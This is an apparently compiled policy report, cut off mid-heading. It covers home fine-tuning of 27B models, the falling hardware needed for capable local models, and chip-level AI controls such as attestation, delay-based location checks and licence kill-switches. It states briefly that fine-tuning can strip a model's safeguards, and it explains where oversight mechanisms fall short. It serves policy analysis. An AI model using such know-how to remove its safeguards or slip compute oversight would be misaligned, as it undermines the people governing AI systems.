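A gaming card with 24 or 32 GB of memory can fine-tune a 27B model overnight if it trains a small set of added parameters instead of the model's own weights. This is enough to teach the model a format, a set of tools or a narrow skill. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, can fit on the same card but takes much longer, especially for agent tasks. Training a comparable model from scratch is still far beyond what such a card can do.

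### Why full training does not fit

Training repeats the same step many times. The model predicts the tokens of some example text, and the software measures the error. The software then works backwards through the layers to calculate a gradient for each parameter, which is how much the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. A procedure called the optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the parameters.

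Fine-tuning needs more memory than inference. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages of past gradients for every parameter. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* notes that developers often store these values at higher precision than the weights. A common training set-up takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter.

| | Bytes per parameter | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 54 GB |
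| Gradients at 16 bits | 2 | 54 GB |
| Second copy of the weights at 32 bits | 4 | 108 GB |
| Adam's two averages at 32 bits | 8 | 216 GB |
| Total | 16 | 432 GB |

The second copy is there because many adjustments are too small to register in a 16-bit number. Leaving it out and storing Adam's averages at 8 bits would cut the total to 6 bytes per parameter, but a 27B model would still need 162 GB, more memory than a DGX Spark has.

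### Training a small addition instead

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains an addition to each weight matrix:

*W′ = W + γBA*

W is the original matrix and γ is a fixed number that scales the addition. B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so their product has the same shape as W even though they contain far fewer numbers. The small dimension they share is called the rank. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. Together, B and A form an adapter, which the user can store separately or merge into the model.

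The largest matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, measure 4,096 by 14,336 and hold 58.7 million weights each. At rank 16, B and A together have 16 × (4,096 + 14,336) = 294,912 parameters. The seven matrices in each layer hold 218 million weights in total, and their adapters have 1.3 million parameters, about 0.6 per cent of that number. Only the adapter parameters need gradients and optimizer state.

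At 16 bits, the frozen weights of a 27B model still take up 54 GB of memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, 2023) reduces this by storing the frozen weights at 4 bits, while keeping the adapters at higher precision. Its 4-bit format is designed for weights that follow a bell curve. The method also compresses the scaling factors used to convert the weights to 4 bits, and it can move optimizer data to system memory when usage spikes. Dettmers fine-tuned a 65B model into a strong chatbot in 24 hours on a single 48 GB card.

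### The memory sum for a gaming card

Training also has to store some intermediate results, because the gradients depend on them. Software can save memory by storing only what each layer passes to the next and recalculating the rest when it computes the gradients. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, and each passes on 5,120 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, this takes 64 × 5,120 × 2 = 655,360 bytes per token.

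The table applies this to a 27B model and a 4,096-token example. The adapters have 135 million parameters, or 0.5 per cent of the model's total.

| | Full training | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 54 GB | 54 GB | 15.2 GB |
| Other training data for the weights | 378 GB | – | – |
| Adapters, at 16 bytes per parameter | – | 2.2 GB | 2.2 GB |
| Intermediate results | 2.7 GB | 2.7 GB | 2.7 GB |
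| Sum | 435 GB | 59 GB | 20 GB |

With QLoRA, a 24 GB card could handle training examples of up to about 10,000 tokens and a 32 GB card about 22,000, but overhead makes the real limits lower. Unsloth, for instance, recommends 18 GB just to run the previous Qwen 27B model at 4 bits. Training on a recording of a 100,000-token agent session would need 66 GB for the intermediate results alone, so the user would have to split the recording or let the software move those results to system memory.

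Measurements from real training runs broadly agree with this estimate. The figures below for Qwen2.5-7B and the 14B model come from *AQLoRA* (2026), those for the Llama models from *FinLoRA* (2024), and the one for the 27B model from MindStudio's *How to Fine-Tune Qwen3 27B Locally*. (A GiB is 7 per cent more than a GB.)

| Model | Precision of the frozen weights | Memory used |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 bits | 19.1 GiB |
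| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 bits | 10.0 GiB |
| 14B model | 4 bits | 12.4 GiB |
| Qwen 27B | 4 bits | about 19 GB |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 bits | 30.9 GB |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 bits | 8.3 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 bits | 42.8 GB |

The Llama figures are for small adapters. FinLoRA trained only 4.7 million parameters on the 8B model at rank 8. That number matches adapters on three attention matrices in each layer, out of seven matrices in total.

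Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 Fine-tuning Guide* says the newest 27B model needs 24 GB for QLoRA. It recommends processing one example at a time and shortening the examples if memory runs out. Yotta Labs (2026), which has a reason to stress the difficulty because it rents out larger cards, agrees that 24 GB is enough but calls it tight. LoRA without compression needs a much larger card. Unsloth says only that it takes more than 36 GB, but the 16-bit weights alone take 54 GB, and Yotta Labs recommends an 80 GB card.

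Owners of smaller cards can train smaller models. According to Qwen, a 14B model fits on a 16 GB card. A DGX Spark has enough memory to fine-tune a 70B model with QLoRA or a 27B model with uncompressed LoRA.

### How long it takes

Passing one token forward through the model takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Full training takes another two to pass the error back through each layer and two more to calculate the gradients of the weights, for a total of six. LoRA skips nearly all of the weight-gradient calculation, so it needs slightly more than four, or about two thirds as many. But recalculating the intermediate results to save memory adds another two, which brings the total back to about six.

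Suppose a user has 10 million tokens of training text, such as 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. Training a 27B model on all of it once takes

*6 × 27 billion × 10 million = 1.6 × 10^18 operations.*

An RTX 5090 can do about 210 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak. If it averages an assumed 30 per cent of that, the run would take about seven hours. This estimate leaves out the computation needed for attention and for decompressing the weights, but even at half the speed, the run would finish within a day.

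Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses 3 billion parameters per token, so the sum is a ninth as large, though its training software may use the card less efficiently.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using an instruction-following dataset and a reasoning dataset. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example and ended with the same error, but it needed a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) about ten times as high. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B with little training data, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives instructions for repeating the experiments.

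Which matrices an adapter trains matters more than how many parameters it has. In Thinking Machines Lab's tests, an adapter with 250 million parameters on the attention matrices alone did worse than one with 240 million on the other matrices, which contain most of the model's weights. Small adapters like FinLoRA's may therefore learn less, though they save memory.

LoRA performs worse than full fine-tuning when the data contain more information than the adapter can hold. Thinking Machines Lab cites research that found networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that memorising a typical dataset takes about 1 bit per token. At that rate, an adapter with 135 million parameters could memorise 270 million tokens, 27 times as many as the example run contains. This rough estimate suggests that a home user will run out of time or good data well before the adapter runs out of capacity.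 LoRA also does worse than full fine-tuning with large batches, though both methods worked best with small ones.

Compressing the frozen weights seems to reduce performance only slightly. In AQLoRA's tests on the 7B model, QLoRA scored 88.8 per cent and 16-bit LoRA scored 89.0. Dettmers also found that QLoRA preserved the performance of 16-bit fine-tuning.

Models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning can differ internally even when they score the same. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA forgets less of a model's earlier training. But LoRA also adds strong new directions to the weight matrices, which cause most of the forgetting that occurs. These directions can build up when a user fine-tunes the same model repeatedly, so someone who wants a model with several skills may do better to train a separate adapter for each and switch between them.

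### What fine-tuning at home can change

Fine-tuning works best for behaviors that examples can show directly. A user can teach a model to answer in a fixed format, follow a company's coding style or call a particular set of tools. Fine-tuning might fix some of the failures described earlier, such as Gemma's calls to tools that only the customer had, or Devstral's tendency to retry almost the same failed edit. It can also weaken the safeguards a developer built into a model.

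Fine-tuning on these machines is much less likely to turn a 27B model into one that can manage long, open-ended projects. The original developers train on trillions of tokens, and 10 million more can add only a little knowledge. Dettmers's 2023 chatbot reached 99.3 per cent of ChatGPT's score on a benchmark of chat answers, but such a narrow test can mislead, because a model can learn to write convincing answers without learning to solve harder problems.

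Narrow training can also damage a model's other abilities. Unsloth advises users who want to preserve a model's reasoning to use reasoning examples for at least 75 per cent of the training data, and Qwen's documentation recommends the same share. Users should therefore also test the trained model on other kinds of work.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times and the software scores the attempts, for instance by checking the answer or running tests. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. The user needs a way to score the attempts but no worked examples.

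A tiny adapter is enough for reinforcement learning. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning, even at rank 1. The company's explanation is that each attempt produces only one score, which carries about one bit of information. With about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter had about 3 million parameters.

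LoRA also saves memory here because generating the attempts and training on them can share one frozen copy of the model. Unsloth says that reinforcement learning on Qwen3.8-27B works in 24 GB but doesn't say how long a run takes.

For a run of 320,000 attempts at 1,000 tokens each, an RTX 5090 would need 46 days to write the attempts one at a time with the 27B model, at about 80 tokens per second. Training the model on them, at the speed of the seven-hour run above, would take another nine or ten days. If the card could write 16 attempts at a time at half the theoretical maximum speed, the writing would take about four days and the whole run about two weeks. An 8B model would need about four days in all.

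Larger runs soon become impractical. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known early reasoning model, took 5.3 million attempts. If each attempt were 5,000 tokens long, the same card would need about three years to make that many with a 27B model.

Agent tasks are harder still because each attempt is long. Suppose an attempt reads 100,000 tokens of files and tool output and writes 4,600 tokens, the average per request in Zhu and colleagues' coding data. At the speeds used above, and a writing speed of 35 tokens per second in a long session, the RTX 5090 would spend about a minute and a half reading, two minutes writing and four minutes learning. It could complete about 60 attempts in an eight-hour night, not counting the time the agent's tools take to run. The KV cache alone takes 6.6 GB per attempt, so the card could hold at most two attempts at once.

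Many of those attempts would teach the model nothing, because the method learns by comparing attempts at the same task, and it can't learn from the comparison if they all fail. If the model solves a task 10 per cent of the time, eight attempts will all fail in 43 per cent of cases. At a 1 per cent success rate, they will all fail in 92 per cent. kalomaze's *RL Learning with LoRA* also describes the density of the learning signal as the main bottleneck. Each attempt also needs a fresh copy of the files and an automatic test that the model can't cheat.

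The best candidates are therefore short tasks that the model already solves some of the time. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved far more of its coding tasks within five attempts than in a single attempt, which suggests there may be room for this kind of improvement. Several cards can also share the work of generating attempts. Each needs its own copy of the model, but after every update they only have to exchange the adapter, which is about 270 MB at 16 bits.

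### Training from scratch, and the EU's thresholds

Training a model from scratch updates every parameter, so it needs the full 16 bytes for each one. The arithmetic is an even bigger obstacle. Qwen reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Training a 27B model on that much text would take 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about 3.6 million times as many as the overnight fine-tuning run. Finishing in a year would take roughly 2,900 RTX 5090s, which would cost about $19 million at recent prices. They would also need connections fast enough to work together.

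The EU's AI Act uses the same measure to decide which developers have extra duties. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' practical indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

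If a modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. The table compares these limits with the overnight run, assuming one RTX 5090 at 30 per cent of its peak. The entry for a typical 1B model comes from the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The smallest example comes from PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, which gives the range for eight small models that the guidelines cite.

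| | Operations | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 27B model on 10 million tokens | 1.6 × 10^18 | 7 hours |
| A third of the smallest model cited in the guidelines | 2.5 × 10^22 | 13 years |
| The lower limit when the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 17 years |
| Training a typical 1B model from scratch | 10^23 | 50 years |
| Training a 27B model on 36 trillion tokens | 5.8 × 10^24 | 2,900 years |
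| Systemic-risk threshold | 10^25 | 5,000 years |

Home fine-tuning is thousands of times too small to reach any of these limits. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and says it may change its approach as the technology develops. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that experts and EU governments have also urged an update to the systemic-risk threshold because tens of models were about to pass it. Such an update would presumably raise the threshold, putting it even further beyond a home machine's reach.

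A limit based on computation can also miss modifications that matter. The same seven-hour run could teach a model to format invoices or to operate a new set of tools, using the same number of operations. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) argues more broadly that small open models that people can adapt cheaply undermine rules designed around large amounts of computation.

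The developer's duties also apply only to models placed on the EU market, which includes giving a model away in the course of a commercial activity but generally not keeping it for private use. A modifier who counts as a developer only has to document the changes and the new training data, though the safety duties also apply if the model has systemic risk. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

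A separate rule depends on the modified system's purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone whose changes turn an AI system into a high-risk one, such as a tool for screening job applicants, may become its legal provider. The main duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 and could cover a small business that fine-tunes a model on a single gaming card.

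## How fast has the hardware requirement fallen, and will it keep falling?

From 2023 to early 2025, the number of parameters needed for a given benchmark score fell roughly tenfold a year. The best model that fits on one gaming card meanwhile stayed about 6 to 12 months behind the best model anywhere. That lag can grow even while the parameter requirement falls, since a home machine can gain new abilities every year but improve more slowly than the cloud. A rule meant to contain one particular capability depends on how fast the parameter requirement falls, while a rule meant only for the most advanced systems depends on the lag.

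### The same score from a smaller model

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found that the size of open-weight models averaging more than 35 per cent on six tests fell about tenfold in a year. The tests covered knowledge, science, maths, reasoning and following instructions, and the best model averaged 52 per cent. Puri used results for more than 5,000 models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face. The size for each date is the 25th percentile, meaning that a quarter of the models above 35 per cent were smaller. The leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the result describes roughly the year before that.

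The 25th percentile can fall even if no better small model has appeared, for example when hundreds of hobbyists upload variants of one good small model. Puri also dates each model by its first configuration file, so a model that improved later counts as having been good from the start, though Puri thinks such cases are rare.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, reached a similar rate by another route. They define a model's capability density as

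*capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters*

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same score. A 4B model that does as well as a 12B reference model has a density of 3. To estimate the effective count, Xiao and colleagues trained six reference models of 5 million to 800 million parameters and measured how their errors on the test answers shrank with size. They used stronger published models to relate those errors to test scores, then worked backwards from a model's score to the size the reference model would need.

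Across 29 open-weight models and five tests, the highest density so far grew exponentially:

*ln(highest density) = 0.007 × days + constant*

The doubling time is therefore ln 2 ÷ 0.007 = 99 days, or about 3.3 months. For example, a 2.4B model from February 2024 matched Mistral 7B, which was four months older and three times the size. Osman's *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) cites a later version of the study, which covers 51 models and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, or about elevenfold growth a year.

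The reference models were much smaller than the models they were used to measure, so the effective sizes depend on a long extrapolation. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models. They also found that pruned and distilled models usually had a lower density than the models they came from, which suggests that better training explains more of the trend than compression does.

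Scores collected by Epoch AI show how much the choice of test matters. These three models did about equally well on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. MMLU-Pro covers a wider range of subjects.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Weights at 4.5 bits | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B) | January 2025 | 33B | 18.6 GB | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 (Qwen3 8B) | May 2025 | 8.2B | 4.6 GB | 61% | 74% |
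| Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 4.2B | 2.4 GB | 61% | 52% |

The 8B model matched the 33B model on both tests, so the size needed fell fourfold in four months, and the hardware needed went from a gaming card to an ordinary laptop. Hunyuan 4B, from the Chinese company Tencent, kept up only on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. On MMLU-Pro it did slightly worse than a 14B Microsoft model from April 2024. The size needed had therefore fallen eightfold by August on GPQA Diamond, but not on MMLU-Pro.

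### Better models or better chips?

Saad-Falcon and colleagues separated progress in models from progress in hardware. They paired each year's best local model with the best local hardware and gave each pair about a million standalone questions. Half were real chat messages, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. A chat answer counted as a success if an AI judge rated it at least as good as a much larger model's answer. The other questions had known correct answers.

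| Year | Model | Hardware | Questions answered successfully | Successes per watt (2023 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B (47B) | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 1 |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 2.3 |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 5.3 |

The last column divides the success rate by the chip's average power draw. This ratio rose 5.3-fold. Models contributed a factor of 3.1 by raising the success rate from 23.2% to 71.3%, and chips contributed a factor of 1.7 by cutting average power from about 293 watts to 171. The newer chips also finish sooner, so they contributed a larger factor, 5.9, to the 18-fold drop in energy used per correct answer.

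These figures don't show how far the memory requirement fell, because the machines' memory also grew. Mixtral fits on a 24 GB card when compressed, whereas gpt-oss-120b needs a computer with far more memory. The 2024 result is better evidence, since Llama answered twice as many questions as Mixtral with a sixth of the parameters. But the 2023 baseline may be too low, because the study lists Mixtral without the "Instruct" label that marks a version trained to follow requests. The difference may partly reflect that training. Progress on reasoning was also much slower for the hardest problems.

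Improvements in models have lowered the memory barrier more than improvements in chips have. Nvidia's top gaming card went from 24 GB to 32 GB in one generation, an increase of a third, while the model size needed to reach Puri's fixed score fell tenfold in a year. Unified-memory computers brought a larger increase in capacity than the gaming card did.

### Facts take up space

Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that this shrinking has a limit. A model can solve many sums with one general method, but it has to store the year a particular university was founded. Even if it can narrow the year to 500 possibilities, it needs about 9 bits to store the right one. Earlier research estimated that these models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter.

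Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the obscure, and compared 100 open-weight models with known release dates. If facts compressed as well as the densing law implies, scores for models of the same size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. They rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li accepts that reasoning and other skills fit into ever fewer parameters. In mixture-of-experts models, knowledge followed the total number of parameters more closely than the number used per token, so a model that knows a lot still needs a lot of memory, even if it runs fast because it uses few parameters per token.

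Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) shows the same split. Qwen3.5 27B beat OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium setting, 55 to 46 on an index of agent tasks. On a test of factual knowledge and avoiding made-up answers, it scored −42 against GPT-5's −10. The much larger Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, scored −30.

This limit probably matters less for agents than for chatbots, because an agent can look facts up online or in files. It still has to know enough to recognise what to look up.

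### How far home models trail the best ones

Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on one gaming card with the best models of any kind. Based on each card's memory, it limited model size to 28B parameters for the 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40B for the 32 GB RTX 5090. On the RTX 4090, a 27B model at 4 bits takes 13.6 GiB, the KV cache for 8,000 tokens takes 6.6 GiB and overhead takes 2 GiB, for a total of 22.2 GiB out of the card's 22.4 GiB.

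It then drew one trend line through the top small models' scores and another through the leading models' scores, and measured the average gap between them in months. The small models lagged by 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's combined index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on LM Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers.

For example, OpenAI's o1, a leading cloud model, scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. Just over seven months later, in July 2025, EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74 per cent. It was also within two points of o1 on MMLU-Pro and within one on the Artificial Analysis index. By then, however, xAI's Grok 4 had reached 87 per cent on GPQA Diamond, so the seven-month lag left EXAONE 13 points behind. Matching o1 also required a card with more memory than an RTX 4090, because EXAONE needs nearly 25 GiB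 by Epoch's own calculation.

If developers tune small open models to benchmarks, as Epoch suspects, the real lag may be longer than benchmarks suggest. The longer lag on LM Arena fits that suspicion, since its ratings come from users' votes and there are no fixed answers for a model to learn. But votes are also an imperfect measure of capability. Google's Gemma 3 27B got the same rating as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting, though Gemma scored 43 per cent on GPQA Diamond and o3-mini scored 77.

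On LM Arena, the best small models gained 125 points a year and the leading models gained 80. At those rates, the 79-point gap between them in August 2025 would close in less than two years. That seems unlikely, because a developer who finds a better way to train a small model can usually apply it to a large one.

The 8,000-token context that Epoch assumed looks far too short for an agent, but newer models largely compensate by fitting more tokens in the same memory. Qwen3.8-27B can keep about 108,000 tokens in the 6.6 GiB that Epoch allowed for the cache.

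### The gap in 2026

Epoch's data end in August 2025. In April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on Artificial Analysis's index, level with GPT-5 at its medium setting. GPT-5 had come out eight months earlier, so the lag looks similar to the one Epoch measured. The comparison favors the small model, though, because GPT-5 had a stronger setting than medium. The leaders in April, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 57.

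Small models had still improved quickly. On the same index, Google's Gemma 3, released in March 2025, scored 10, and gpt-oss-20b, released that August, scored about 24. Willison (2025) quotes Artificial Analysis calling gpt-oss-20b the most intelligent model for a consumer graphics card at the time of its release, although a Qwen model is slightly ahead in Epoch's table.

In August 2026, Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion (Willison, 2026). Qwen3.8-27B's predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, scores 38 on the same version of the index, according to the AI vendor Qubrid.

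The best open models had also improved. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports a score of 60 for GLM-5.3, released that same month. The best open model was then about 8 points ahead of the best one that could run on a gaming card, compared with 9 in April.

Scores from different months are not on the same scale. By late November, Artificial Analysis's page for Qwen3.8-27B listed the same model at 20 because the company had switched to harder tests. When most strong models score near the top of a test, their scores can hide large differences between them, so a one-point gap on the old index may be much wider on the new one.

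The model also needs a lot of time to get its scores. On the new index, it scores 20 at its highest reasoning setting and 10 with reasoning switched off. At the highest setting, it averages 29 minutes per task on hosted hardware that generates 64 tokens per second. An RTX 5090 generating 28 to 40 tokens per second, the range estimated earlier for long sessions, would need 46 to 66 minutes. Part of the progress of small models therefore requires more time from the home user instead of more memory.

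The agent scores given earlier are also mixed. Qwen3.8-27B scores higher than the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 at operating a desktop but lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1. These results are still consistent with a lag of 6 to 12 months, but they don't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

### What could slow the fall

Memory has become much more expensive since these machines went on sale. The DGX Spark's launch price comes from Engadget, and the other prices were given earlier.

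| | Launch price | Price in October to November 2026 | Price per GB, launch to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 32 GB | $1,999 | $6,599 | $62 to $206 |
| RTX 5080, 16 GB | about $1,000 | about $2,000 | $62 to $125 |
| DGX Spark, 128 GB | $3,999 | $6,995 | $31 to $55 |

The RTX 5090's price more than tripled in under two years, nearly doubling each year. If the model size needed for a given score still falls tenfold a year, the cost of the memory it needs falls about fivefold a year. Price increases at this rate would cancel the gain only if models took about a year to halve in size, instead of three or four months. The increases most affect people who want to keep up with the newest models and need the largest card to do it. Epoch called its result accessible when an RTX 5090 cost under $2,500, and the card now costs more than two and a half times as much.

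People who already own a card don't face this cost. Osman notes that an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, once ran Llama 2 and now runs Qwen's 27B models.

The leading open models are also growing. DeepSeek's R1 had 671 billion parameters in January 2025, and Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion eighteen months later. This growth makes the best open models harder to run on home machines, but it doesn't raise the hardware requirement for tasks that smaller models can already do. It may even improve small models, since developers can distil them from stronger teachers.

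The trend would face a bigger threat if developers stopped publishing their models. From January 2025, Alibaba offered its largest models, the Max line, only through its own services, but it kept releasing smaller ones that home users can run, such as Qwen3.6-27B. In August 2026, it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes the release as a change of strategy, and notes that other Chinese companies had been competing for the lead in open models while Alibaba held back.

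No single company controls the supply of downloadable models. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis counted six models from five developers among those that use only 3 to 4 billion parameters per token. If all such developers stopped publishing, the models people had already downloaded would keep working, and better harnesses and home fine-tuning could still improve them somewhat. But home users can't train a 27B model from scratch, so the hardware requirement for a given capability would probably fall little further. The requirement would not rise, though the hardware could become more expensive.

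### Dated forecasts

Osman, whose company helps customers run AI on their own hardware, predicted in mid-2026 that by late 2027 one 32 GB RTX 5090 would run a new, smaller model of similar ability to GLM-5.2. He called this conservative. By his count GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, about 28 times as many as a 27B model. Closing that gap requires halving the parameter count nearly five times, which would take 17 months at the densing law's rate, almost exactly as he forecast.

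The forecast nearly came true within months on the Artificial Analysis index, where Qwen3.8-27B scored one point below GLM-5.2 in August 2026. But Osman didn't name a test, and whether the forecast comes true may depend on which one is used. If Li is right, a 27B model will still store far fewer facts than GLM-5.2 at the end of 2027, however well it reasons.

Osman's own historical example suggests a slower pace. He says that Qwen's 27B models surpassed the 405B version of Llama 3 about 21 months after the Llama model came out, again without naming a test. That is a fifteenfold reduction in parameters, or about one halving every five months. The true rate could be higher, because a smaller model might have been enough to match the Llama model.

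Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) predicts more broadly that any frontier capability will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, and concludes that this complicates the options for regulation. If the prediction holds, a gaming card will run models that match the leading cloud models of November 2026 before the end of 2027.

The evidence for this prediction is stronger for exam questions and short tasks than for long unattended work. The last open-weight model that METR measured had a fifth of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which was released the same month. Measuring the time horizon of a model like Qwen3.8-27B would test the prediction much better than another index score would.

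## How do hardware controls on AI work, and which chips do they cover?

The hardware controls in use today mainly cover data-centre chips, and most of them only check where a chip is. Researchers have designed mechanisms that could count a chip's operations or switch it off when a licence runs out, but these still need years of development. US export controls have applied to a few gaming cards, but only when they are exported to China and other restricted countries. Someone running an agent on a gaming card at home in the United States faces none of these controls, and the best-known proposals for strict limits on AI wouldn't restrict that person either.

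A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software a chip loads when it starts) that monitors, verifies or limits what the chip does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that chips are an appealing place for controls because they are physical objects, which are harder to copy than data and algorithms, and because a few companies control the supply of advanced chips.

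### Proving a chip's identity

Attestation lets a chip prove its identity. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 during manufacture. A verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the verifier checks the signature with the matching public key. The number changes every time, so nobody can reuse an old signature. The chip can also report which firmware it is running.

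Nvidia built these features for cloud customers who wanted proof that a machine's owner could not read their data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that a developer might use them to show a regulator that a safety test had run, or that a training run had stayed below a limit. That would require much more secure hardware, because Nvidia did not design the H100's protections to withstand an owner who attacks the chip physically.

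### Checking location by signal delay

A chip that can prove its identity can also show roughly where it is. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so:

*greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2*

Light travels 300 km per millisecond, so if a signal takes 4 milliseconds to go from the server to the chip and back, the chip is within 600 km of the server. The real distance is usually much shorter, because signals in cables are about a third slower and network equipment adds delay. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but would need another device to make it seem closer. Using several servers narrows down the area. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS would not work because its signals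 are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from most of China, but not to tell one data centre from another nearby. The check also can't show who is using the chip or for what, so a person running an agent at home in a permitted country would pass it.

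Estimates of the cost differ. Ansari cites one of less than $1 million to set up and maintain several dozen servers over several years. Transformer reports another of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Either would be small compared with the roughly $1 billion worth of chips that, Transformer also reports, smugglers moved to China in three months.

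### Licences that expire and counters of operations

Under a licensing scheme, a chip works normally only while it has a valid licence. Ansari describes a design by the security researcher James Petrie in which the chip generates a random number and the licensing authority signs it to grant a certain amount of use. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, and each calculation uses up part of the allowance. The chip stops when no new licence arrives, so blocking the authority's messages would not help the owner.

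Petrie's design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. When the allowance runs out, the blocks halt those pieces and the chip stops working properly. Each block uses fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

A less strict scheme from the research organisation RAND would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its computing performance. That would make large training runs impractical, but it might not stop an agent. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a 27B model needs 54 billion to write a token. If the limit slowed only arithmetic and not memory, the chip could still write up to 183 tokens per second. Reading a 100,000-token prompt would take about nine minutes instead of a few seconds, but an agent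 that kept its cache would rarely have to read that much at once.

Nvidia opposes off-switches and argued that they would give hackers a way in, in a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The objection has some force, since anyone who stole the signing key or found a flaw in the licence check might disable many chips at once. It is weaker against location checks, which don't need an off-switch.

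Counters would record how much computation a chip has done. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory accesses, but Nvidia included them to help engineers find faults, and the owner can access them through the firmware. A counter used for enforcement would have to stay accurate even if the owner tried to falsify it.

A limit on total computation would also miss most home use, because one RTX 5090 would need thousands of years to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A count of operations doesn't show whether the chip was running an agent, a chatbot or a game.

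### Limits on linking chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, so another approach is to slow that exchange. Ansari describes a proposal that grew out of a request for comments from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The proposal would let chips communicate at full speed within an approved group, but at less than 1 GB/s with any chip outside the group.

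Newer training methods weaken this idea because they need far less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. In one run, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

The proposed limit would restrict running a model even less. A model that runs on one gaming card needs no link. Two machines that divide a model the size of Qwen2.5-32B by layers exchange about 10 KB per token. At 25 tokens per second, that is around 0.26 MB/s, about 1/4,000 of the limit.

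### A sealed processor that inspects the work

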